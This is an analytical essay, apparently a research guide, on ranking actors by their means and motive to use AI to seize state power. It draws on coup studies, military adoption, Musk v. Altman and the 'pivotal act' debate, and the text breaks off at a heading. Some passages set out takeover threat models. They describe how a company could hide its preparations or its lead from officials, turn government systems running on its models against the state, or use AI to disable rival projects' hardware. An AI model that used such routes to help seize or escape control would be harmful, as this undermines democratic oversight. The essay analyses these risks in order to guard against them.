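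Access also depends on computing power, which determines how many copies of a model someone can run. A hundred thousand copies amount to a workforce rather than the helpful assistant that ten would provide. Even a leading company can be short of computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials rejected a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies partly because they doubted that Anthropic had enough capacity. Whoever divides up a limited supply can favour their own projects, so an analyst should ask how much computing power an actor can claim without anyone else's approval.

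The analyst should also count how many people would have to cooperate before an actor's instruction reached the model unmonitored. The NSA has access to Mythos, but the president would have to go through officials and analysts to use it. Any of them might refuse, so the old check on rulers would still operate. That check would be gone if he could instruct the model directly, with nobody watching.

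### Where the main actors stood in December 2026

| Actor | Highest likely level | Strongest AI within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives and a few senior staff at leading US AI companies | Deciding what the next model learns | Unreleased models |
| Other technical staff at those companies | Internal models, usually with limits | Some unreleased models |
| Heads of leading Chinese AI companies | Deciding what the next model learns | Their own models, about three months behind the best public US ones |
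| US security agencies and armed forces | Restricted models, possibly private copies | Models of the Mythos class |
| Leaders of China's ruling party | Private copies, possibly more | The best Chinese models |
| Rulers of smaller states | Private copies | The best open-weight models |
| Small coalitions with no insider | Private copies, if they can get the hardware | The best open-weight models |

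The evidence for a place in the top row is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI, because Mills's sources described those two companies. Google probably belongs there too, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that its Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of capability. A place in the top row is not enough for a high score on means as a whole, because a chief executive has no army and no power to make law.

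The US government is difficult to place. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reported that the Defense Department had cut its use of Claude and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Whether that amounts to a private copy depends on whether OpenAI can see how the military uses the models and can switch them off. The government can also order that other people's access be reduced, as it did in June. Such an order can lengthen the lead of whoever keeps access, though it does not let any official use a stronger model.

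The level for China's leaders depends on whether the party can tell a company what to train, which is uncertain. Knowing about distillation gives the party much less control than directing it would. A coalition's level depends on its members, and recruiting one person who can alter a training run unnoticed moves it from the bottom row of the table to near the top.

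## Scoring means: what else is needed to control a state

To control a state, an actor must get people to obey or make it impossible for them to resist. This takes more than the plans, designs, software and messages that an AI model produces, and AI companies mostly lack the other things needed. For example, the head of a leading AI company can decide what the next model learns, but cannot arrest anyone, collect taxes or command troops.

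### What happened to the inventor of the CAT scanner

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why companies that invent a product often lose the profits to someone else. He argued that an invention makes money only when combined with complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. If the invention is easy to copy, most of the profit can go to whoever owns those assets.

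*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, gives the example of the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use it, which EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. EMI had lost the lead to Technicare by 1978, and General Electric quickly overtook both. In 1979, the year EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

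EMI might have kept its lead if nobody had been able to copy the scanner. Teece argues that strong patents or secrecy give an inventor time to build or buy whatever it lacks. The main remaining danger is that someone else gains exclusive control of an asset the inventor needs, which he says rarely happens without a government's cooperation.

An AI company that wanted to control a state would face rivals that can catch up with its models and a government that already controls the army, the police and the prisons. A president can choose among several AI companies with similar models, but there is only one army, so the president has the stronger bargaining position until one company gains a lead that the others cannot close.

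The comparison with business has limits. Courts enforce a contract between an inventor and a manufacturer, but no court would enforce an agreement between an executive and a general to share power after a coup. Profit is also different from control. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), Teece lists AI among the "enabling technologies", which many industries can build on, and says that the pioneers of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value. An AI company could pass most of the economic benefit on to its customers and still have considerable power over them if they could not manage without its models.

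### Having a technology and using it well

An actor can have both a strong model and an army and still fail to combine them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls this a problem of adoption capacity. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build a military innovation and an organisation that can adapt its recruiting, training and operations to it.

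His later article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the aircraft carrier as an example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but the British were the best in the world at using battleships, and at first they saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. *War on the Waves*, in Military Strategy Magazine, likewise blames Britain's failure on its command structure and doctrine, since all three navies had similar technology available.

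According to Horowitz, an innovation is harder to adopt if it disrupts what an organisation sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Replacing soldiers with AI could do both. A head of government who ordered it would need help from officers who stood to lose their careers, and they could delay it for years without openly refusing an order. Someone building a force from nothing wouldn't need to win over such officers, but would start without bases, weapons or experience.

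Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to whole economies. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that assessments of national power focus too much on who produces new technology and too little on diffusion, meaning how widely a country uses it. The Soviet Union, for example, launched the first satellite in 1957, but its factories and offices were slow to adopt computers, and its economy fell further behind. An analyst who scores a government by the best model built inside its borders risks the same mistake. The analyst would learn more from how many tax offices, police forces and army units use strong AI in their daily work.

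### Seven assets, and how far AI could replace them

Seven assets matter most for turning AI output into control of a state. The times in the table are rough judgements that assume AI keeps improving quickly.

| Asset | Main holders in December 2026 | Could AI replace it? | How soon, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Armies and police | Partly, through drones and robots | Years, with large factories or the army's cooperation |
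| Legal authority | Legislatures, courts, heads of government | No, but AI can help a holder use more of it | Some uses are possible now and cheap |
| Legitimacy | Elected governments, courts, established parties | No, but persuasion can strengthen or weaken it | Unpredictable, and exposure could destroy it |
| Revenue | Tax authorities, large companies | Largely, if AI does most paid work | Probably years, with heavy spending on computing |
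| Chips and energy | Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities | No, because AI runs on them | New chip plants take years and cost billions of dollars |
| Manufacturing | Industrial companies, above all in China | Partly, through robots | Years, because someone must first build the robots |
| Daily contact with the public | Phone, social media and AI companies, broadcasters, local officials | Largely | Already happening, at low cost |

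Armed force secures control by making refusal dangerous. Legal authority is easier to use because people obey it out of habit. A bank freezes an account when a court orders it to, without soldiers having to force it. AI can't issue a valid court order, but it can help those who already have authority. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's tax return while leaving his friends alone. Governments can also use the law against AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes how the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, threatened to invoke a law that would have let it effectively commandeer Claude.

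Legitimacy reduces the number of people a ruler has to coerce. An AI company is unlikely to create much of its own, but it may be able to borrow some. Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which elections continue, but political parties use biased AI systems from big technology companies to help select candidates, and end up with candidates the companies like. Voters accept the results because they are getting richer.

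Revenue pays for everything else, and its source affects whom a government must listen to. Hadshar compared AI to oil, which by her rough figures provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. It may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, or because it still depends on other taxpayers. If the second explanation is right, a government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Such a government would also depend on those companies, so the analyst should ask whether it could replace the money if they stopped paying.

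Chips and energy differ from the other assets because AI cannot run without them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, so neither an American president nor the head of an AI company controls the whole supply. Data centres are large, fixed in place and easy for a government to disconnect. Manufacturing turns designs into drones, robots and more chips. AI might cut design work from years to days, but someone still has to build the tools, test the product and ship the parts.

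AI companies' main strength is their daily contact with the public. A company whose assistant answers people's questions, writes their letters and manages their appointments knows a great deal about them and can influence what they believe. This knowledge and influence are most useful for gaining power gradually, and would help much less against a police unit with a warrant.

### Soldiers, officials and bystanders

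An actor who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would need far fewer other assets from anyone else. Davidson and colleagues argue that a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Three battalions of 600 soldiers each are less than 2% of an army of 100,000.

The other 98% still matter, because they have to stand aside. Hadshar explained that small forces win by controlling information, so that everyone believes the coup has already succeeded. Robots could replace the soldiers who join a coup, but the plotter would still have to convince the rest that resistance was hopeless, or have enough machines to defeat them.

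Powerful machines have not made coups more common so far. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops with coup attempts around the world from 1979 to 2019. After allowing for military spending, wealth and type of regime, they found that the predicted chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5% at a low level of mechanisation and 1.8% at a fairly high one. They suggest that tanks make fighting inside an army bloodier, so plotters who are unsure of their support hold back. Tanks are also easy to spot and obstruct. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, many never left their bases because civilians blocked the gates.

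Automation would remove some of this protection. A plotter who commanded uncrewed machines would not have to worry about crews changing sides, and a drone can fly over a blocked gate. But he would still have to guess how the rest of the army would respond, and it might respond more aggressively than usual because firing on a robot kills no fellow soldier. Choulis and colleagues draw on research suggesting that officers show restraint during coups mainly because they fear a war between soldiers of the same army.

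Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from early 2025 that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 10,000 robots around the clock would cost about $1.6 billion a year at $18 an hour, or about $88 million at $1. Large companies and most governments could afford either. But the estimate doesn't address whether robots are skilled enough for the work, and the same report says they need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

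AI could replace officials sooner than soldiers, because much of an official's work is reading, writing and deciding. Replacing officials would also remove people who might refuse or report an improper order. Davidson and colleagues consider this especially dangerous in bodies that exist to check the government, such as electoral commissions. The main delay is institutional, because ministries have to buy the systems and legislatures, courts or trade unions may object.

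Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armies would also take a long time to adopt AI, because military procurement is slow, existing suppliers resist replacement and soldiers distrust technology they don't understand. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders believed they were racing Nazi Germany. She is more afraid of a long delay followed by a sudden rush, since an army with little experience of AI would not know how to check it.

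The Manhattan Project is a weaker precedent than it looks. A new organisation developed the bomb, and a bomber unit formed and trained for the purpose dropped it. Nobody had to replace airmen already serving in other units, the kind of change Horowitz's theory predicts will be slow. Hadshar's worry about a rush is more persuasive, because a war can overcome resistance that has lasted for decades. An analyst should therefore expect automation to be slow in peacetime and give a separate, higher estimate for wartime.

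### A company with better AI against a government with an army

A company might have AI one generation ahead of everyone else's but no armed force, while its government has an army, police, courts and the previous generation of AI. In an open confrontation today, the government would almost certainly win, because it knows where the executives live and where the data centres are, and it can send police to either without good AI.

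The company's best chance would be to obtain the missing assets before the government reacted. It would succeed only if it built or gained control of a sufficient force in less time than officials took to notice and then act. Suppose the work would take 24 months at ordinary industrial speed, officials would notice after five months, and they would need three more to agree on a response and carry it out. The company would then have eight months, so its AI would have to make the work more than three times as fast.

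Now suppose the work looks like a normal robotics business for 22 months. The company then has 25 months and needs no speed-up. (All these numbers are invented.) So how visible the preparations are can matter as much as how good the AI is. Davidson and colleagues note that building a significant military force is currently slow and hard to hide, but worry that a company could openly build a large industrial base and later convert it to military use. Governments that want to keep *N* small need to watch what factories could make as well as what they make now.

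Officials may also be slow to act on what they see. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that a total government takeover of AI development in either country depends on how the government perceives the risk and on leaps in the technology. A company that concealed how far ahead it was could make the risk look smaller and gain time. Disagreement within the government would also help the company. A legislature that distrusts the president may defend it, sometimes for good reasons, and some officials may hope to work there.

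The company could have greater means than the government if the army and the ministries ran on its models. It might then be able to disable the government's systems or turn them against it, and the government's large army would be worth much less. The same would be true if the company's newer AI could break into automated weapons that the older AI could not protect. Automation therefore frees a head of government from soldiers who might refuse an order, but exposes him to anyone who can take over the machines. Using several suppliers and keeping some human units reduces this exposure, but also leaves more people who can say no to him.

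The company might never need a confrontation. Hadshar expects powerful organisations to rely less on robot armies than on damaging their opponents' reputations and making deals in which other actors let them continue in exchange for something they want. The important assets for this are money, contact with the public and good strategic advice, and a leading AI company could have all three. The company should therefore score higher for means in a ranking of actors by gradual influence over a state than in a ranking by ability to seize it suddenly.

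The two sides could also cooperate. A head of government and a chief executive each have much of what the other lacks, and together they might have nearly everything they need. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that the United States has no productive and predictable balance between AI firms and the state. A bad balance could mean constant conflict, or an alliance too close for either side to check the other. If such an alliance is plausible, the analyst should score it as a coalition, as well as scoring each member separately.

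For a sudden seizure of a large democracy, the company's chief executive still gets 0.5 for means. The head of government also gets 0.5, because he legally commands an army whose officers can still refuse an illegal order. But he is closer to 0.8 than the executive is, because as AI improves he can use public money and his existing authority to replace people who might refuse him. The executive would have to build an army or take control of the state's.

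## Scoring motive: judging ambition from words and conduct

If a president and a chief executive have equal means but only one would use them illegitimately, that one is more dangerous. Motive is the hardest of the three factors to observe, because leaders rarely take personality tests for researchers and anyone planning to seize power has good reason to deny it. Analysts therefore have to infer motive from what leaders say and do.

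### Counting images of power

The psychologist David Winter scores speeches for three motives: achievement, affiliation and power. He defines the power motive as a concern with having an impact on others. *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician* (Winter, 2011) describes three kinds of power image: strong actions that affect other people (including force, persuasion and unrequested help), actions that stir strong emotions in others, and concern for reputation or prestige. A coder counts the images per 1,000 words and compares the result with similar speeches. For modern US presidents, Winter uses first inaugural addresses and rescales the scores to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

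Among US presidents, the power score has a correlation of 0.55 with entering a war and 0.41 with historians' ratings of greatness, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in war entry and 17% in the ratings. Neither outcome is an illegitimate seizure of power. Reformers and plotters can both score high because both want to affect other people. Barack Obama's 2009 inaugural address scored 70.7, about two standard deviations above average, and he left office on schedule eight years later.

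The score also depends on the comparison group. Obama's speech announcing his candidacy had 11.2 power images per 1,000 words, not far below the 13.8 in his inaugural address. But it scored only 47.2, because Winter compared it with the announcements of other candidates in 2008, several of whom used a lot of power imagery.

Another difficulty is that Obama's speechwriter, Jon Favreau, wrote the inaugural address. Winter replies that Obama chose a writer whose words felt right to him, and that the two passed the draft back and forth four or five times. This defence is fair for a president who edits his speeches, but less convincing for a chief executive whose lawyers rewrite every statement.

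Winter has also compared crises that led to war with similar ones that did not. *War Motives* lists nine such pairs. The war crisis had the higher motive score in eight of them, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. Jason Quinn and Laurel Stone objected that in most pairs both crises belonged to the same long conflict, so the "peaceful" one may only have postponed the war. Winter replied in a letter to the journal Inference that he had matched the cases closely on purpose and that at least two pairs involved separate conflicts.

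### Unscripted answers, and coding by machine

Margaret Hermann's leadership trait analysis reduces the speechwriter problem by relying mainly on interviews and press conferences. It scores seven traits: need for power, belief in one's ability to control events, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, distrust of others, bias towards one's own group, and focus on tasks rather than relationships. To score need for power, for example, a coder calculates how often the speaker's verbs express an attempt to gain, keep or restore influence over others.

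Need for power and belief in one's control over events, taken together, bear directly on AI power concentration. Hermann expects leaders who score high on both to challenge limits on their authority, and leaders who score low on both to respect those limits. Her 1980 study of 45 heads of government linked traits like these to how independently their countries behaved abroad. However, a leader who ignores allies may still obey the courts at home, so evidence that such traits predict foreign policy only indirectly supports using them to predict a coup.

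Both methods used to require a lot of trained labour. Winter wrote in his letter that human coders could easily reach 90% agreement and that nobody had programmed a computer to come close. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) reports language models that match human accuracy and work 99% faster, though they were trained on stories that people wrote about ambiguous pictures.

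Ring (2026), in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, found a larger gap. Ring, who helped develop one of the three models he compared, ran them on 1,358 sentences from Winter's training manual. Their power scores correlated with the expert answers at between 0.61 and 0.78, while human coders must reach more than 0.85 agreement to count as trained. The best model found 143 of the 189 sentences containing power imagery and wrongly flagged 21 others. Ring also advises caution with texts other than picture stories, which include political speeches and company blog posts.

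The choice of model can also affect the result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-examines a study by Birkenmaier and Lechner, who tried three kinds of algorithm on the speeches, posts and interviews of German-speaking politicians, then used only the best performer for their main analysis. An analyst who ranks executives this way should check whether a second reasonable model produces the same order.

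Text scores are therefore most useful for spotting a change in one person over time, in the same kind of setting. They are too weak to justify raising anyone's motive score from 0.2 to 0.8.

### Which signals governments heed

Governments have to judge the intentions of foreign leaders, and they have much more information than an outside analyst. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how they do it in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

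In theory, observers should give most weight to actions that use up resources or limit what the actor can do later. A promise that does neither doesn't help to tell a peaceful leader from an aggressive one, because both can make it. Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders often relied instead on vivid personal impressions, including an opponent's tone of voice and mood. Neville Chamberlain put great weight on Hitler's personal assurances until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet aims.

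Officials' prior beliefs also affected their judgments. Those who already distrusted Germany saw its early moves as proof of hostility, while Britain's ambassador in Berlin, who did not distrust it, discounted many of the same moves. The American cabinet secretaries Cyrus Vance and Caspar Weinberger never changed their minds about the Soviet Union while in office, although Vance faced hostile Soviet actions and Weinberger faced reassuring ones.

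Intelligence agencies made a different mistake by inferring intentions mainly from weapons. Some American estimates of future Soviet weapons already relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions, so the reasoning was circular. An analyst who gives a chief executive a high score for motive because he controls powerful AI makes much the same mistake, since that control already counts towards his score for means.

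Yarhi-Milo did not test who judged correctly, so her study can't show that either method is better. It does show that experienced people with access to secret information can disagree about what the same costly act means. The rule of settling terms before naming anyone therefore applies to evidence of motive too, and it helps to have someone who likes the person being judged score the same evidence.

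### Dark traits and fanaticism

Some researchers look for character traits that would make a person dangerous in any powerful post. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises an essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann about the "dark tetrad": narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. Althaus and Baumann argue that people with these traits raise the risk of catastrophe when they gain power, and that better tests could help institutions keep them from gaining it. For example, "non-malevolence" could be required of anyone who holds political office or has influence over powerful new technologies.

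Some evidence suggests that such traits are more common among autocrats. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros profiled 157 leaders who competed in 81 elections, including 14 with autocratic tendencies (University of Amsterdam, 2020). Their article, *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), compares these 14 with the other leaders on both dark and ordinary traits. But 14 is a small group, and scholars who rate a leader's personality usually know how he governs. They may call him a narcissist partly because he attacks judges, in which case the rating isn't independent evidence that he will attack judges.

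Screening also has practical problems. A manipulative candidate has the most reason to cheat on a test and may be the best at it, and a government that controlled the test could use it to disqualify its opponents. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear how large the problem is and that very little work exists on it. Analysts who can't examine someone should not diagnose them. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater rule forbids its members to offer a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined, and a ranking doesn't need one. A statement about conduct, such as "he dismissed three auditors in a year", is more useful than "he is a narcissist", and other people can check it.

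Others worry at least as much about ideological fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. Unlike most people with dark traits, a fanatic may be ready to die for the cause. By one count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800. It is also easier to detect from a distance, because fanatics often publish their beliefs, as Hitler did with *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power.

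One objection is that conquerors don't need an ideology. The early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions and still killed on an enormous scale, which suggests that the real danger is a great imbalance of power. The usual reply is that values determine what a dominant power does. A ranking can include both views by scoring the imbalance under means and values under motive.

A second objection is that studies of bad leaders exaggerate the importance of personality and neglect the followers who keep those leaders in power. This is a good criticism of how past dictatorships have been explained, but it would be weaker if AI replaced many of the followers.

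Dark traits and fanaticism probably affect how much harm a ruler would do more than they affect the chance that he tries to take power. Plenty of people without either might stage a coup out of ordinary ambition, or to stop a rival from doing it first. An analyst who ranks actors by expected harm should therefore use these traits mainly to estimate the harm, and should also raise the motive score only if the person's conduct supports it.

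### Ranking evidence by its cost

An act is better evidence of motive when someone with innocent aims would be unlikely to accept its drawbacks. This gives a rough order of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Usual cost to the actor | Innocent explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Almost none | Salesmanship, or a speechwriter's taste |
| Private messages | Little, unless they leak | Anger, joking or bargaining |
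| Turning down control, or leaving when others refuse it | Money, status or a valued project | Tiredness, better prospects, or distrust of colleagues |
| Removing checks on oneself | Allies and reputation, sometimes legal trouble | The check was slow, unfair or badly run |

A statement can rank higher as evidence of motive if it hurts the speaker. A candidate who promises to jail judges when most voters dislike the idea loses votes by saying so, and should be taken more seriously than one who says it to a cheering crowd.

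Turning down control can count strongly in someone's favour, but only if they could really have had it. George Washington, for example, gave up command of the American army in 1783, when he had more personal authority than anyone else in the country. A chief executive who says that nobody should control superintelligent AI, but keeps enough votes to block the board, has not given up any control.

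Removing a check is the best evidence of motive because the actor takes a risk in doing it and it makes a later seizure of power easier. The analyst should look at what replaced the check. A president can justify abolishing a slow oversight office by creating a faster, independent one, but not if they leave the post empty. Removing the check is evidence of motive, and the empty post is an opportunity. Because both come from the same event, the analyst should note the link when combining the scores.

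### The evidence in *Musk v. Altman*

A lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders produced an unusual amount of evidence about people who control frontier AI. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders disagreed about who would control it. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that OpenAI executives emailed Musk that they worried he "could become a dictator". In the email, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work), and questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough, and later suggested folding OpenAI into his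 car company, Tesla. According to Axios, he left after the other founders refused to give him more control.

The email is better evidence than a public statement because it was written seven years before the lawsuit and not for a jury. But its senders were negotiating against Musk at the time, and they recorded their own fear rather than any plan of his. Their fear was also partly about means. They objected to a structure in which one person *could* become a dictator, which is a good objection whoever that person is.

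Musk's departure is weightier evidence, since he gave up his part in a project he had helped to create and fund. He may have left because he strongly wanted control, or because he no longer trusted the people spending his money. Wanting control of a company is legal and common, so none of this shows that he would take control of a state illegitimately.

At the trial, Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken an agreement to keep it a nonprofit working for humanity's benefit. OpenAI portrayed him as having wanted control himself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company dismissed his claims as sour grapes and said he wanted to help his own AI business, xAI.

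Much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty. The Standard reports that Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was asked whether she had thought Altman honest by autumn 2023 and said "Not always". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him, and the chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy.

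If the critical witnesses are right that Altman has been dishonest, an analyst should give less weight to his reassurances, but would still not know whether he wants to seize power. In 2023 the board dismissed him and then took him back within a week, which shows that it could not make its decision last. The episode is weaker evidence of his motive, because much of the staff had threatened to leave unless he returned.

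*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely. The court therefore never decided whether the founders' communications had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it, or whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk said he would appeal. Nobody had asked the court to decide whether Musk or Altman would misuse control of powerful AI, and an analyst should not treat the result as clearing Altman or condemning Musk.

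### How far a sign should move the estimate

Applying Bayes' theorem to motive requires a starting probability, and Latin American history provides a rough one. In *The Quest for Uncontested Power* (2021), the political scientist Ignacio Arana Araya examines 25 presidents who tried to change their constitutions to increase their own powers between 1945 and 2012. His wider dataset, as described by Carnegie Mellon University, covers more than 300 presidents in the Western Hemisphere from 1945 to 2021. Dividing 25 by 300 gives about 8%. The two sets cover different years and countries, and some constitutional changes are legitimate, but 10% is a reasonable figure for an example.

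Suppose 100 out of 1,000 leaders are ambitious, meaning they would be willing to take power illegitimately. Suppose also that 40% of the ambitious leaders and 5% of the others show a certain sign, such as removing an important check on themselves. Then 40 ambitious leaders and 45 others show it, so the estimated chance that a leader who shows the sign is ambitious rises from 10% to 47% (40 out of 85).

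The other 915 leaders don't show the sign, and 60 of them are ambitious, so the estimate for a leader in this group falls only to 6.6%. The absence of the sign is weak evidence against ambition because 60 of the 100 ambitious leaders in the example never show it.

If 20% of the leaders without such ambition showed the sign instead of 5%, seeing it would raise the estimate to only 18%. Grand public statements about changing the world are probably at least that common among the heads of AI companies, so they should change an estimate very little.

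A second sign of the same strength would raise the estimate from 47% to 88%, but only if it were independent of the first. Ten newspaper articles about one email count as a single sign, and two dismissals in the same week may also count as one if they came from the same quarrel.

Finding no signs of ambition is even weaker evidence when outsiders would miss most of them. If they would notice only a quarter of the signs, finding none would lower the estimate from 10% to just 9.2%. *Musk v. Altman* exposed years of private emails, texts and diary entries from a few people at one company. Most generals, party officials and rival executives have never had their private records exposed this way, so an analyst who simply counts suspicious messages will rank people partly by whether they have been sued.

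On the three-level scale, a motive score of 0.8 should require at least two independent signs of ambition, each involving some sacrifice or risk and having no good innocent explanation. A score of 0.2 should require that others saw the person turn down a real chance to gain or keep power. Most candidates will fall between the two and get 0.5.

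## Scoring motive: fear of rivals and belief in one's own good rule

People who don't love power and show none of the usual signs of ambition might still seize it. They might think that somebody worse is about to seize it, that falling behind even a harmless rival is unsafe, or that everyone would be better off under their rule.

### Someone worse will do it first

The preemptive argument runs as follows:

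1. Somebody will soon use AI to take control.
2. That person would rule worse than I would.
3. I can act first.
4. So I should take control myself.

People have often been wrong about the first premise. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two occasions when well-meaning experts in the United States were convinced they were racing a totalitarian enemy. Fear of a Nazi atomic bomb led to the Manhattan Project, but Germany had decided against a comparable effort. In the late 1950s, fear of a "missile gap" led to a rapid build-up of American long-range missiles, although the Soviet Union was not ahead. A version of the same argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) concedes that not every such effort is a mistake.

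The atomic scientists could fairly reply that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, even if unlikely, would have been terrible enough to justify starting the project. That argument didn't justify continuing after they learned that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at that point, but most of his colleagues stayed.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing short of taking control would stop the worse person. The most serious defence of acting alone tries to show this for a related danger, AI that nobody controls. Critch (2022) sets out this defence in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in order to rebut it. Its supporters argue that AI as capable as people could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with human values very carefully. If the first group to build a safe system lets other projects continue, they say, one of them will probably build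 an unsafe system. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware, perhaps with drones that disable their chips, and they call this a pivotal act. Some add that the group should then hand all lasting decisions back to a wider public process, so they are not asking for anyone to rule.

Critch agrees about the danger but disagrees that one company must deal with it alone. Before a company has AI this powerful, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Merely planning a pivotal act also does harm. Staff who leave take the plan with them, and rival companies that hear of it fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks.

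A commenter on the post replied that supporters of a pivotal act doubt that evidence will sway global institutions, and that this is not a logical mistake. The commenter added that it is no use telling them this is the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the UN to care. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching safety through many acts by many institutions, which is harder to coordinate but requires less extreme risk-taking.

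Someone who has tried and failed to persuade governments has a better case for acting alone than someone who never tried. A promise to hand power back is weak either way, because a group that can shut down every other AI project by force can also ignore a request to step down.

### Falling behind a harmless rival

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

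The argument for seizing power has three premises. A rival who is friendly today may change his mind or lose office to someone worse. Nobody can enforce a promise between rivals. And a leader who falls far enough behind in AI will not be able to defend himself. The conclusion is that a leader must get ahead and stay there, even if he would be content with neither side dominating.

This argument is more convincing the more the loser stands to lose. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal his intentions because it was an island. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis considers the dilemma worst when expansion is the only route to security, and mild when defence is easier than attack. The third premise is therefore the one to examine, and is most plausible when AI is improving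 so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

Inside a well-governed country the dilemma is usually mild, because courts and police protect the loser. A chief executive who loses the AI race there may lose a fortune but can expect to keep his freedom. The dilemma is much worse in weak states. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) argues that some African rulers exclude rival ethnic groups from power, at the risk of civil war, because of a commitment problem among elites who share power. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) explains in a note on his later book that none of these elites can credibly promise not to stage a coup, so they all build personal networks in the security services. An analyst should give this motive more weight where the loser of a power struggle can expect prison or death.

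Trying to get ahead of a rival may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state might begin by spying on the rival's project, then secretly degrade its training runs, openly attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. It would have reason to act whether it expected the project to succeed or fail, because success could leave it at the rival's mercy and failure could release AI that nobody controls.

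This deterrent works only against projects that other states can find and reach. It may also do little to stop a president who wants to use AI to take over only his own country, since foreign governments may not care or may even be pleased.

Fear can also make leaders more willing to risk an accident. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials racing a rival might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI.

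### When two leaders who prefer to share both grab

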